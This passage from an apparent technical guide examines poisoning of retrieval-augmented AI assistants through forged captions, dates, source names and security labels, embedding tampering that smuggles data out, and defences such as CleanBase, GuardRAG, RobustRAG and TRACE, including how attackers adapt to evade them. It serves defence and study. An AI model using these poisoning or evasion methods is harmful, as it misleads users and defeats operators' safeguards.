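Permission filters use one kind of metadata, the labels that control access. Another kind, which includes titles, captions, dates, source names and tags, influences which chunks rank highly and which ones the model treats as reliable. A single record usually holds both kinds, even though the person who writes a caption should rarely decide who may read the document.

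| Field | What a false value can do |
|---|---|
| Title or caption | Bring a false claim into the results for a chosen question |
| Date | Make an old rule outrank the current one |
| Source | Make an anonymous claim look official |
| Owner or tenant | Show one customer's documents to another |
| Classification or permitted readers | Open the salary memo to interns, or hide the travel policy from staff |

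A false security label can also help a planted document. If someone marks the genuine travel policy as restricted, most employees' searches will no longer return it, so a forged policy won't have to compete with it in the results.

### False captions on genuine images

Some systems search images as well as text, and embed both the image and its caption. If q, I and t are the embeddings of the question, the image and the caption, the score is

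α × (q · I) + (1 − α) × (q · t)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the image counts. An attacker who can't change the image can still raise the score by rewriting the caption. With α at 0.5 and an image similarity of 0.3, a caption that raises its own similarity from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the total from 0.35 to 0.55.

*Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) presents MM-MEPA, an attack on this weakness. The attacker knows neither the search model nor the answering model. For each target question, they have GPT-4.1-mini write several captions that contain a false claim, discard those that match the image poorly, and keep the one closest to the question. Discarding poor matches is meant to defeat any check that captions fit their images.

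The researchers added one false caption per question, left the images unchanged, and kept the genuine image-caption pairs in the index. The system retrieved one pair for each of 230 questions from MultimodalQA and two pairs for each of 2,511 questions from WebQA. The ranges in the table cover two answering models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA.

| Questions and search model | False caption retrieved | Accuracy before and after | Attack success rate |
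|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 40% | 45–60% → 31–41% | 40–50% |
| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 38% | 38–48% → 26–34% | 37–48% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 44% | 45–59% → 29–39% | 40–53% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 87% | 29–38% → 7–11% | 73–92% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 89% | 36–38% → 6–8% | 52–65% |
| WebQA, FLAVA | 89% | 37–39% → 6–8% | 52–64% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 94% | 35–39% → 5–6% | 55–67% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 11% | 32–34% → 28–30% | 24–25% |

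The WebQA results are the most worrying. Searches using CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP still returned a genuine image for 53% to 65% of questions, but accuracy fell below 10%. The false caption must often have misled the model even when it also had the right evidence.

The top success rate of 92% overstates the strength of the attack, because SigLIP found the right image for only 15% of MultimodalQA questions before the attack, so the false caption had little competition. The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because an answer counted as a success if it appeared anywhere in the false caption. On WebQA, SigLIP retrieved the false caption for 11% of questions, but about 25% of answers counted as successes, so some of them probably matched the caption by chance. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence of harm than the success rates are.

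Edemacu and Shokri tried rewording the questions, which lowered the attack's success rate by 4.5 points at most. They also tried comparing each caption with its image, but this didn't help because false captions matched their images about as well as genuine ones did. A photograph of a stadium, for example, fits a caption with the wrong opening year as well as one with the right year. They suggest comparing the results of several search models, and on WebQA SigLIP's results did differ sharply from the others'. But SigLIP also missed most of the genuine images, so discarding results that the models don't share would lose a lot of good evidence.

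BLIP-2 and LLaVA are old models, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But an attacker who could overwrite existing captions would probably do better than one who can only add entries, because the genuine caption would be gone.

### False dates

Many systems rank recent documents higher. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested a reranker that takes the four most similar documents and scores each one as

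0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency

with a bonus of 0.1 for wording that marks a document as a replacement for an earlier one. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. Suppose the current travel policy has a similarity of 0.90 and last year's has 0.85, and neither gets the bonus. With correct dates, the current policy scores 0.95 and the old one about 0.43. If someone swaps the dates, the current policy scores 0.45 and the old one about 0.93. The similarity scores hardly matter, because the most similar documents usually differ much less in similarity than in recency.

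For each question, the reranker chose from one current document and two outdated ones. When it used correct dates, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests on medicine and law. With wrong dates, it never chose the current document in any of the four subject areas tested, which was worse than ranking by similarity alone.

Language models used as rerankers also respond to dates without being asked to. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages for each query. They then put an invented publication date in front of every passage, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank them again. One passage moved 95 places. On average, the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the test set. If the models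 had ranked by date alone, the top ten would have become 90 years newer, so relevance still mattered far more. Some of the shift may be ordinary instability, because lower-ranked passages had newer dates and any passage that moved into the top ten would make it newer.

Their other test is closer to what an attacker would do. When two passages were equally relevant, putting an old date on the one a model preferred and a new date on the other reversed up to 25% of the models' choices on average. An old rule and its replacement are often about equally relevant, so a false date could easily change which one a model chooses.

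Dates can also mislead the model that writes the answer. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) studies the collection date, which records when a program fetched a copy of a page and does not affect what the page says. In its tests, models received an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and answered a question about a date later than the newer edit. In one example, the older version lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, the newer one lists him with the Boston Bruins, and the question concerns July 16, 2025. One version has July 16 as its collection date and the other has July 17. Both versions also show their edit dates, so the model has enough information to choose correctly.

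Swapping the collection dates of the older and newer versions of a page changed many answers. Across five open-weight models and 595 pages, accuracy was 38 to 51 percentage points lower when the older version had the date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. Telling the models to ignore collection dates did not help. When both dates were months after the question, swapping them changed accuracy by about six points at most.

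The best commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on 128 of the Wikipedia pages, which could be chance. On invented records, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points at its low-effort setting, but mainly because it wrote longer answers that no longer matched the expected wording, and nearly all of these still contained the right answer. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference, because Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model that reasons before it answers, lost 52 points. A company that runs an open model itself should therefore test how dates in the prompt affect its answers before adding them.

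It may be better to leave out dates that the model doesn't need. Oh and colleagues found that five models were 3.5 to 15 points less accurate with the real collection date than without it, although the difference was statistically reliable for only three of them.

### Source names and authority scores

Models also favour some sources over others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. They measured how much adding the name of an invented source changed the probability of each answer. Every model favoured a fact with a named source over one without. Most favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals or social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

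Nobody in that experiment was trying to deceive the models, and the sources gave no evidence for their facts. But the same preference would help an attacker who can type "Finance Department" into a source field. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference, so a forged source name wouldn't always work. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that preferences for particular sources sometimes completely outweighed the content, and simple instructions often failed to correct them.

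Chang and colleagues' experiment is still the most direct measurement of such an attack. Their false documents misled GPT-4o far more often when they had institutional backing and recent dates. The experiment changed the institution and the date together, so it doesn't show how much the institution's name alone contributed.

An attacker may not need to forge a source name. *CiteShade* (2026) describes an attacker who controls one retrieved document and writes it so that the model gives a false answer but cites a different document that the user already trusts. The user would have to read the cited document to see whether it supports the answer, since checking only that the citation leads to a respectable source would not catch this.

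Some systems calculate an authority score instead of relying on a name. AuthGR, for example, scores a web page using its text and a screenshot, taking into account its layout and the amount of advertising. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) argues that attackers can design pages to score well, and cites a disinformation campaign that set up more than 700 fake news sites, copying the designs of real ones. The campaign shows that such copying is possible on a large scale, but not how often the copies receive high authority scores.

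Scores based on citations have a different weakness. *AuthRank* (2025) adapts Google's PageRank to rank computer security documents by who cites them. It found that one version of the score gave false claims high authority if they were mixed with many true ones. An attacker could therefore build up a good reputation with accurate documents before adding a false one. The risk to authority scores has mostly been argued rather than measured. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, ranks documents partly by the reliability of their source but leaves tests with forged source labels to future work.

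### Filters that a language model writes

A language model can turn an employee's request for "the 2025 travel rules for the Paris office" into a search for travel rules, filtered by year and office. *UniACE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, grades whether models write such filters correctly. An error in the office filter would only give a poor answer, but one in a tenant filter could show someone another company's documents.

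An attacker might cause such an error on purpose by hiding instructions in a document that an agent reads before it writes the filter. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) lists a similar attack, prompt-to-SQL injection, on agents that write database queries. This analogy gives no estimate of how often an attack on metadata filters would work.

The safer design is to let the model write only the part of the filter that concerns relevance. Ordinary code then adds the permission condition from the user's login:

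(model's filter) AND (user's permissions)

If the program puts the model's filter in brackets and then adds the permission condition with AND, the results can only include documents the user may read, whatever the model writes. Many query languages apply AND before OR, so if the filter were "2025 OR Paris" and the program left out the brackets, the permission condition would apply only to the Paris documents, and the search would return every document from 2025.

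### Tampering with the embeddings

Someone who can write to the index may also be able to change the embeddings themselves. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) showed that an insider who can add documents to the index and read its backups could smuggle confidential data out of a company by hiding it in the embeddings. Security software scans outgoing documents, but it can't interpret embeddings.

One method uses rotation. The sender takes pairs of numbers in an embedding and turns each pair by an angle that stands for 10 bits of data. A receiver who has the original embedding can compare the two and read off the angles. An embedding with 3,072 numbers has 1,536 pairs, so it can hold

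1,536 × 10 = 15,360 bits = 1,920 bytes

or roughly 300 words. But turning every pair leaves the embedding with almost no similarity to the original, so searches would no longer find the document. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* gives the 1,920-byte figure without this caveat. At 512 bytes, the similarity to the original was about 0.7.

Larger messages are also easier to detect. Wanger trained standard anomaly detectors on clean embeddings and measured how well they distinguished clean embeddings from altered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On real embeddings from an OpenAI model, the better detector scored about 0.6 for 64 bytes, about 0.9 for 256 bytes and 1.0 for 512 bytes. With a different embedding model and far more training data, it scored 0.83 to 0.92 for 64 bytes.

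The detectors did miss very small rotations, scoring about 0.5 on all five embedding models and all three text collections that Wanger tried. Searches also worked normally, with the right document ranked first for 82.8% of reworded questions with or without the rotations. But rotations this small carry much less data. An attacker who knows the detector can also alter embeddings to look more normal than clean ones, though Wanger did not test whether the altered embeddings could still carry a message.

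Someone who wants to steer answers could use the same access to move the embedding of a forged travel policy close to common questions without changing its text. Wanger did not test this, but the defence proposed in the same paper would detect it.

That defence, VectorPin, adds a digital signature to each embedding. When the embedding service processes a text, it computes a hash of the text and another of the embedding. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The service then uses a secret key to sign both hashes, the name of the embedding model and the time. Anyone with the matching public key can later recompute the hashes and check the signature.

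A successful check proves that the holder of the key signed this text and this embedding together, and that neither has changed since. Changing a single number in the embedding changes the hash, so even a tiny rotation would fail the check. Wanger's survey of seven vector stores, including Pinecone, Qdrant and pgvector, found none with such a check built in. Wanger works for ThirdKey and has an interest in VectorPin's adoption, although the software is open source.

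The signature can't show that the text is true. If someone uploads a forged travel policy through the usual route, the service will embed and sign it, and every later check will succeed. Checks will also succeed if an attacker changes the document before it reaches the service, controls the service or steals the key.

By default, the signature doesn't cover the tenant either. Someone could copy the salary memo, its embedding and its signature into another tenant's collection, and the signature would still be valid. VectorPin has optional signed fields for the tenant, collection and record. If the system compares these with where it found the record, it will detect the move. The signature only proves that the tenant label hasn't changed since signing, so a label that was wrong from the start would still pass.

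### Who may set a security label

Security labels should come from the source system or a named person accountable for the document, never from the document's text or an untrusted uploader. If the ingestion program looks for a line such as "Classification: public", anyone who can edit the document can choose who reads it. The same problem arises if a language model reads the document and picks the label, and models often get the list of readers wrong even without an attack.

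For the salary memo, the program should fetch the permissions from SharePoint and ignore any in the file. For a customer's upload, it should take the tenant from the account the customer signed in with, not from a form the customer filled in. A marking such as "SECRET" in the text can still justify hiding a document until someone has checked it, though anyone who can edit a document could then hide it for a while.

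This rule prevents forged labels, but not mistakes at the source. If someone accidentally shares the salary folder with the whole company, the index will copy that permission. An accountable owner can also be careless or dishonest, though the company will at least know whom to ask. And a label that was right when the program copied it can go out of date.

Some documents, such as web pages and AI-written summaries, have no source permissions to copy. For web pages, an operator has to decide who may search the whole collection. Permissions for summaries are harder to set. If an AI assistant combines the salary memo with a project plan, a safe default is to let only people who can read both documents see the summary. That may be too strict if the summary contains nothing confidential, so someone responsible for the originals should be able to widen access.

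Authors have to be able to write titles, captions and claimed dates, so the system can treat these as claims and separately record what it observed, such as which account uploaded the document and when it arrived. If a page names the finance department as its source but came from a contractor's account, the system can rank it lower or ask someone to review it. A document uploaded from a stolen finance account would still pass this check. The arrival time is useful to reviewers, but the results from Oh and colleagues are a good reason to keep it out of the prompt.

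## Whether poisoned documents can be detected or outvoted

An operator can't identify a forged travel policy from upload records if it was uploaded through a stolen finance account, so the operator may have to judge the document by its content. Researchers have two main strategies, screening and voting. Screening checks documents for signs of poisoning and removes those that show them. Voting keeps the documents but has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately, then combines the answers, so one forged policy accounts for only one vote.

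Detection and voting can treat agreement between documents in opposite ways. If five documents give the same travel allowance, a voting system counts that as evidence that the figure is right, while several screening methods count it as evidence that somebody planted the documents. Either explanation is possible, because PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question, but a company may also explain its travel rules on a dozen pages.

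### Odd wording, popular vectors and hidden instructions

The simplest screening method is to measure each document's perplexity with a language model, as a sign of odd wording, and remove the documents that score too high. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, found that this caught texts built by swapping tokens. It couldn't distinguish genuine documents from those that contained a copy of the question or that a language model had paraphrased to match it. Avoiding odd wording barely weakens an attack, because PoisonedRAG worked about as well with a plain copy of the question as with optimised tokens.

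Another check counts how many questions a document ranks highly for. Liu and colleagues' survey of RAG defences lists it among the filters that researchers apply before a document enters the index. The check should catch the near-random passages of Zhong and colleagues, which matched many questions. It is much less likely to catch a PoisonedRAG text, which is written for one question and almost never turns up for others. A genuine page of frequently asked questions would look more suspicious than a PoisonedRAG text because it ranks highly for more questions.

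Some detectors look for hidden instructions, such as telling the model to ignore the other documents. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on six document collections. Meta's PromptGuard flagged 27.9% of genuine documents on average and missed 35.6% of PoisonedRAG texts that copied the question. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4% of genuine documents but missed 98.4% of the same planted texts. Most of these texts make a false claim without giving the model any instructions, so a detector that looks for instructions has little to find.

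### Groups of similar documents in the index

When attackers plant several texts for one question, the texts are usually similar, because each has to match the question and support the same answer. Jin and colleagues propose CleanBase, a method that searches the whole index for groups of similar texts before anyone uses it.

It first embeds every document and links each one to its ten nearest neighbours. It then keeps only the unusually strong links. From a random half of the links, it calculates the mean similarity μ and the standard deviation σ, and it deletes every link whose similarity does not exceed

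τ = μ + 2.5σ

Finally, it looks for groups of at least three documents in which every document is still linked to every other, and removes those groups.

If linked documents have a mean similarity of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.80. Three forged travel policies with similarities of 0.90 to one another would form a group, so CleanBase would remove them. If there were only two forged policies, they would stay in the index, because a group needs three members.

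CleanBase missed 5.7% of the PoisonedRAG texts that copied the question, averaged over the six collections, and the attack's success rate fell from 52.7% to 8.3%. It missed 34.2% of the texts from the version of PoisonedRAG that optimises tokens, which does nothing to keep the texts alike. On Natural Questions, that version still succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 91% without a defence.

CleanBase also wrongly removed 1.9% of genuine documents on average. On Natural Questions, it wrongly removed 1.8% of 2.7 million documents, or about 48,000, although the researchers had planted only 500 poisoned ones. At most about one in 100 of the removed documents were therefore poisoned, and there were too many to realistically review by hand.

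The removals barely affected ordinary questions. Searches found 53.6% of the relevant documents, down from 53.9%, and Jin and colleagues attribute the small drop to overlap between the documents. They also wrote questions about documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. On those, the share of relevant documents found fell from 93.8% to 85.0%. The loss is probably larger for documents that CleanBase itself removes, because PromptGuard wrongly flagged far more documents than CleanBase did, so most of the questions were probably about documents PromptGuard had wrongly flagged.

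CleanBase might delete more legitimate documents from a company's files than from Wikipedia. This year's travel policy, last year's and a version for the Paris office could easily form a group of three, and CleanBase would delete all of them. A company could limit the damage by applying the method only to documents that customers and other outsiders can write.

### Diluting or masking text during the search

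Ordinary chunking sometimes breaks up a planted text by accident. RAGPart, one of two methods from Pathmanathan and colleagues, deliberately splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings in each combination, such as every pair from three fragments. Because the similarity score is a dot product, a question's score with an average embedding equals the average of its scores with the individual fragments, as long as the system does not rescale the average.

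RAGPart runs one search for each combination of a document's fragments and returns the documents that appear most often in the results. Suppose someone has hidden a copy of the target question in one of three fragments of an unrelated document. The fragments score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and the pairs score 0.55, 0.55 and 0.20. A genuine document whose fragments each score 0.6 gets 0.6 for every pair, so it ranks higher in all three searches. Genuine documents still rank well under this method because embedding models tend to place part of a document close to the whole. The method needs more storage and searching, since combining two fragments out of three requires three sets of embeddings, and combining three out of five requires ten.

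RAGMask, the second method, retrieves more documents than the model needs and hides a few tokens of each at a time. If v is a document's similarity to the question and v′ is its similarity with those tokens hidden, RAGMask keeps the tokens only if

v′ + δ > v

where δ is the largest drop the operator will accept. If hiding the copied question lowers a planted document's score from 0.85 to 0.55 and δ is 0.1, RAGMask deletes the copied question and ranks the document again at about 0.55. The same rule could harm a genuine document. In a long staff handbook, a single sentence about travel allowances may account for most of the match, and that is the sentence the employee needs.

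Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both methods reduced the retrieval of poisoned documents on two question sets and four embedding models. In their tests, the attacker inserted text into randomly chosen documents to make them match an unrelated question. Only the inserted text makes such a document match, so diluting or hiding that text should work well. A false passage about the right subject is harder to stop, because all of its fragments may match the question. PoisonedRAG's false passages for HotpotQA, for example, were retrieved even without a copy of the question in them.

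Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for fragile matches without altering the text the model receives. For each question and passage, they disturb the embedding model slightly at random, for example by hiding some tokens, and repeat this 20 times. Each time they calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the similarity score would change if one small set of the model's parameters changed. If the gradients are g₁ to g_R, their consistency is

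‖(g₁ + … + g_R) / R‖ ÷ √((‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_R‖²) / R)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Identical gradients give 1. Two gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0.71, and two that point in opposite directions give 0. A match that depends on a few optimised tokens should change a lot when the program hides some of them. ProGRank therefore lowers the score of passages with inconsistent gradients, and adds a second penalty for the runs that deviate most from the average.

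In the main test, no attack succeeded against the ProGRank defence, as judged by a language model, compared with average success rates of 76% to 91% without a defence. Attacks designed to evade it succeeded 1.6% to 3.4% of the time. But all three attacks in the study optimised tokens, which is the weakness ProGRank looks for, and each question had only 50 genuine passages. The results don't show that it would catch a fluent forgery in a large index.

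On clean questions, ProGRank lowered a score for word overlap with the correct answer from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA, and a similar score from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, exact matches rose from 17.5% to 22.5%, but the results varied too much for that gain to be meaningful. ProGRank took an average of 4.7 seconds per question, compared with 0.9 seconds for GRADA, a simpler reranking defence that let through somewhat more attacks.

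### Removing a suspicious group after the search

*GuardRAG* looks for suspicious groups among the search results for one question. It retrieves ten documents instead of five and removes near-identical copies. It then measures each document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between them. If the distances are 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.68, the largest gap is between 0.35 and 0.65. The midpoint is 0.50, so it groups documents that are less than about 0.50 apart. If the midpoint is above 0.70, it leaves the documents ungrouped, since they are no closer together than ordinary results.

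Each group of three or more gets a suspicion score:

relevance to the question × log(number of documents + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre

GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and passes everything else to the model. The most suspicious group is therefore a large, tight one that closely matches the question. Five PoisonedRAG texts fit that description very well, but so does good evidence.

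The version of PoisonedRAG that copies the question, using five planted texts per question, succeeded on an average of 4.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 0.8% from Natural Questions and 8.0% from MS MARCO across six answering models. About 87% of answers were correct despite the attack.

On clean search results, GuardRAG removed 11.4% of the genuine documents, and 90% of the answers were correct. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages didn't lower accuracy, because GuardRAG discards the copies before it forms groups. But when the extra passages gave the same facts in different words, it removed 35.6% of the genuine documents and accuracy dropped to 72%. Paraphrased repetition is common in company wikis, and it also protected some systems from PoisonedRAG in earlier experiments. Installing a defence of this kind may remove some of that protection.

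### Asking about each passage separately

RobustRAG instead limits each document's influence. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* to guarantee some answers against any poisoned text. The system divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, which may contain one passage each, and has the model answer the question from each group alone. A poisoned passage can therefore affect only the answer from its own group.

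A simplified version with one vote per passage shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose the right answer has a votes and the most popular wrong answer has b. In the worst case, each of p poisoned passages replaces one that supported the right answer and votes for the wrong one. The right answer then has a − p votes and the wrong one has b + p, so the right answer still wins if

a − p > b + p, which means a − b > 2p

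For a majority vote to remain correct, the correct answer's lead must be more than twice the number of poisoned passages, because each one takes a vote from the correct answer and gives it to a rival. If four of five passages support the correct travel allowance and one supports an old figure, changing one correct passage to support the old figure leaves the correct allowance ahead by three votes to two. Changing a second makes the old figure win.

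| Poisoned passages | Votes for the correct figure | Votes for the wrong figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | Correct |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Correct |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | Wrong |

The attack fails with one poisoned passage but succeeds with two. If all five retrieved passages are poisoned, voting can't help, because no vote comes from a genuine document. PoisonedRAG nearly achieved this in its original tests.

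The rule is slightly too pessimistic when an attacker can only add documents, because new documents push out the lowest-ranked passages, not the ones the attacker would most like to remove. If the old travel policy ranked fifth, two poisoned passages would displace it and one correct passage, and the correct figure would still win by three votes to two.

Answers are harder to count than votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG can extract the keywords from each answer, count each keyword at most once per answer, and keep those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without using the passages again. Another version combines the model's next-word probabilities across the groups. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, which limits how far one group can shift the total.

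On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct if a limited number of passages were malicious, no matter what those passages contained. They mainly considered one malicious passage among ten. The other correct answers have no such guarantee, though many might survive a real attack. When tested, PoisonedRAG and hidden instructions succeeded about 10% of the time, down from more than 90% without RobustRAG.

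Voting needs enough passages that answer the question, and ordinary searches often return fewer than three. If two passages support the right answer and the others abstain, that answer leads by only two votes, and the rule can't guarantee it against even one poisoned passage. Retrieving ten passages may help, but only if the extra ones contain the answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues make the same objection to voting, and add that running the language model once per document takes too much computation for many systems. Answering from each document separately also works poorly when a question requires combining facts from several documents. RobustRAG's larger groups let the model combine some of those facts, but leave fewer votes.

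Xiang later helped design ReliabilityRAG (2025), which also has the model answer from each document separately, but uses disagreements between the answers to decide which documents to drop. *GuardRAG* compares these methods with its own, giving each ten retrieved documents. The table shows the range of attack success rates across Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO when Llama 2 13B wrote the answers.

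| Defence | Three poisoned documents | Five poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68–74% | 77–87% |
| RobustRAG | 20–33% | 62–76% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 12–18% | 30–48% |
| GuardRAG | 3–12% | 2–8% |

The voting methods weaken sharply between three and five poisoned documents, as expected, since with five out of ten the genuine documents can at best tie, and only if every one of them gives the right answer. GuardRAG does well in both columns because it finds larger groups more easily. RobustRAG brought little or no benefit with GPT-4o, which resisted the attack better on its own.

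In the tests by Jin and colleagues, ReliabilityRAG took 163 seconds per question on one graphics card, compared with 8 seconds for an ordinary system. When an attack filled about 95% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG lowered the attack's success rate only from 95% to 85%.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who has read about a defence can write documents to avoid it. The CleanBase and GuardRAG papers each test their own defence against this kind of attack. The CleanBase figures are averages over six collections, and the GuardRAG figures are for HotpotQA.

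| Defence | How the attacker adapted | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase | Had a model reword the texts to differ from one another | 47% | 20% |
| CleanBase | Optimised the texts to match the question but not one another | 39% | 37% |
| GuardRAG | Split five texts into two different groups | 76% | 6% |
| GuardRAG | Chose five texts out of 15, using feedback from the defence | 77% | 23% |

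CleanBase missed 96.1% of the optimised texts on average, and all of them on three of the six collections. The survey by Liu and colleagues misreports this average as a maximum of roughly 96%. The attacker in this test knew every detail of CleanBase and of the RAG system, including the embedding models. When the attacker knew only the general method and asked a language model to vary the wording, CleanBase missed 20.3% of the texts.

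Jin and colleagues argue that CleanBase still helps because evading it weakens the attack. For the optimised texts, the success rate without any defence fell from 49% to 39%. Planting two texts instead of five, which CleanBase can't detect, lowered PoisonedRAG's success on a set of financial questions from 42% to 29%. But an attacker who uses CorruptRAG loses very little by planting fewer texts, because it works well with only one per question. GuardRAG also misses such small attacks, since it never removes a group of fewer than three texts.

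GuardRAG still removed 99% of the texts when the attacker split the five into groups of three and two. It removes only one group per question, so the two groups were usually close enough to count as one, probably because all five texts concerned the same question. When the attacker chose texts using feedback from the defence, GuardRAG removed only 72% of them, and 64% of answers were correct.

Voting is more vulnerable to the opposite tactic, in which forged documents back each other up. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model reads each document separately and reduces it to short factual claims. An auditor checks whether the claims agree, another step decides whether they are enough to answer the question, and a last model writes the answer from the approved claims without seeing the documents.

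The auditor gives each claim a risk score:

R = I × (1 − S)

Here I is the claim's influence, meaning how much it changes the answer, and S is its support, meaning the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65. A single forged travel allowance with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9, so the auditor rejects it. If an attacker instead plants three documents with the same false figure, and one genuine policy disagrees, each false claim agrees with two of the three other claims. Its score falls to 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and it passes. The genuine claim has no support, so the auditor rejects it if its influence is above 0.65.

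Yu and colleagues tested this tactic, which they call consistency collusion. It got past the auditor 70.3% of the time and through the whole system 63.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues' survey cites the 70.3% figure as the share of multi-agent audits that collusion bypasses, but it comes from this one system. The system did much better against single planted documents, with the attack succeeding on 2.1% of questions, compared with 27.5% without a defence.

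With this protection, Cordon-MAS declined to answer 40% of questions even when nobody was attacking it, because it found too little certified evidence. It was usually right when it did answer, and overall it answered about 49% of questions correctly, compared with about 53% for an ordinary system. A medical service might accept that refusal rate, but an office assistant would probably lose its users.

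Yu and colleagues also tested a prompt instructing the model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text. The attack's success rate fell only from 34% to 24%. In some cases the model's reasoning mentioned the contradiction, but its final answer was still the attacker's, so a warning in the prompt is a weak substitute for keeping poisoned text away from the model that writes the answer.

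Yu and colleagues argue that no check using only the documents can distinguish coordinated forgeries from genuine agreement, and suggest also using information about where each document came from. For example, a voting system could count one vote per uploading account instead of one per document. A contractor who uploads five forged policies would then have one vote, although someone with five accounts could still get five votes.

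### How far to trust the published results

Designers usually test their own defences and nearly always report good results. A survey by Liu and colleagues found that 108 of 118 papers on RAG protection reported an improvement, nine reported mixed effects and one reported that protection got worse. Only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adapt each one to the previous replies, whereas 51 allowed a single question. Liu and colleagues also had serious concerns about how 72 of the papers handled uncertainty, because those papers gave single figures without error ranges or repeated runs.

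These counts cover privacy, copyright and access control as well as poisoning. Adapting over several questions matters most when the attacker wants to extract a secret. An attacker who plants documents may never need to question the system, but does need to know how it screens documents. The poisoning research is better than the rest by that standard. The survey rates adaptive testing as sound in about half of the 47 papers on poisoning, hidden instructions and attribution, compared with about a third of the others.

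Small samples are a problem even in papers that test adaptive attacks. Cordon-MAS let through 2% of attacks on one sample of questions from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 26.5% on another. A difference of a few points between two defences is therefore weak evidence that one is better. An operator should test both on the company's own documents, using attacks written to evade each defence.

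### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If screening and voting both fail, an employee may notice that the assistant has given the wrong travel allowance. The simplest way to trace the error to the document that caused it is to remove one retrieved document at a time and ask the question again. If removing a document restores the correct answer, that document is the likely cause.

Removing one document at a time fails when two forged policies support the same figure, because the other forgery remains. The investigator then has to remove documents in combination. Five retrieved documents have 31 combinations, and testing them all is reasonable after a complaint but far too slow for every question. RAGuard, a defence that repeatedly leaves out documents before it answers, took an average of 118 seconds per question in Yin and colleagues' tests.

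RAGForensics, a tracing method from 2025, starts from a suspected wrong answer and uses a language model to identify which retrieved texts support it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which doesn't need the wrong answer as input. It measures which words in each document most increase the model's tendency to begin an answer. It discards punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps phrases that recur in several documents. It then steers the model towards each phrase and checks whether the same influential words still recur. If they do, TRACE raises an alarm, and the recurring words often include the attacker's answer.

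TRACE detected 88% of attacks on three open models when each attack used five PoisonedRAG texts per question, and it identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81% of cases. It also raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. If attackers targeted one question in 1,000, an operator who ran TRACE on every question would get about 150 false alarms for each attack it caught. The false alarms matter much less after a complaint, when someone already has reason to suspect the answer.

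Agreement between genuine documents can cause false alarms in TRACE too. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, its false alarm rate rose to 39%. It would also miss a single forged document, because it looks for words that recur. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

A trace shows which document changed the answer, but not whether anyone meant to deceive. The document might be a forgery, an outdated policy or an honest mistake. The upload record can help determine which, and can also help find documents that no screening method flagged. If the forged policy came from a contractor's account, the company can check everything else that account uploaded.

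The company can identify who else received an answer based on the forged policy only if the assistant logs which chunks, and which version of each, went into every prompt. The company can then correct those answers before anyone books a trip or pays an expense claim.

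## How current a permission must be

A log of which chunks went into each prompt can also reveal errors caused by stale permissions. For example, it might show that the assistant quoted the salary memo to someone who had left human resources two days earlier. Nobody forged anything, and the ingestion program copied the permission correctly, but the index still held the old copy after the permission changed at the source.

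### Which copies go stale

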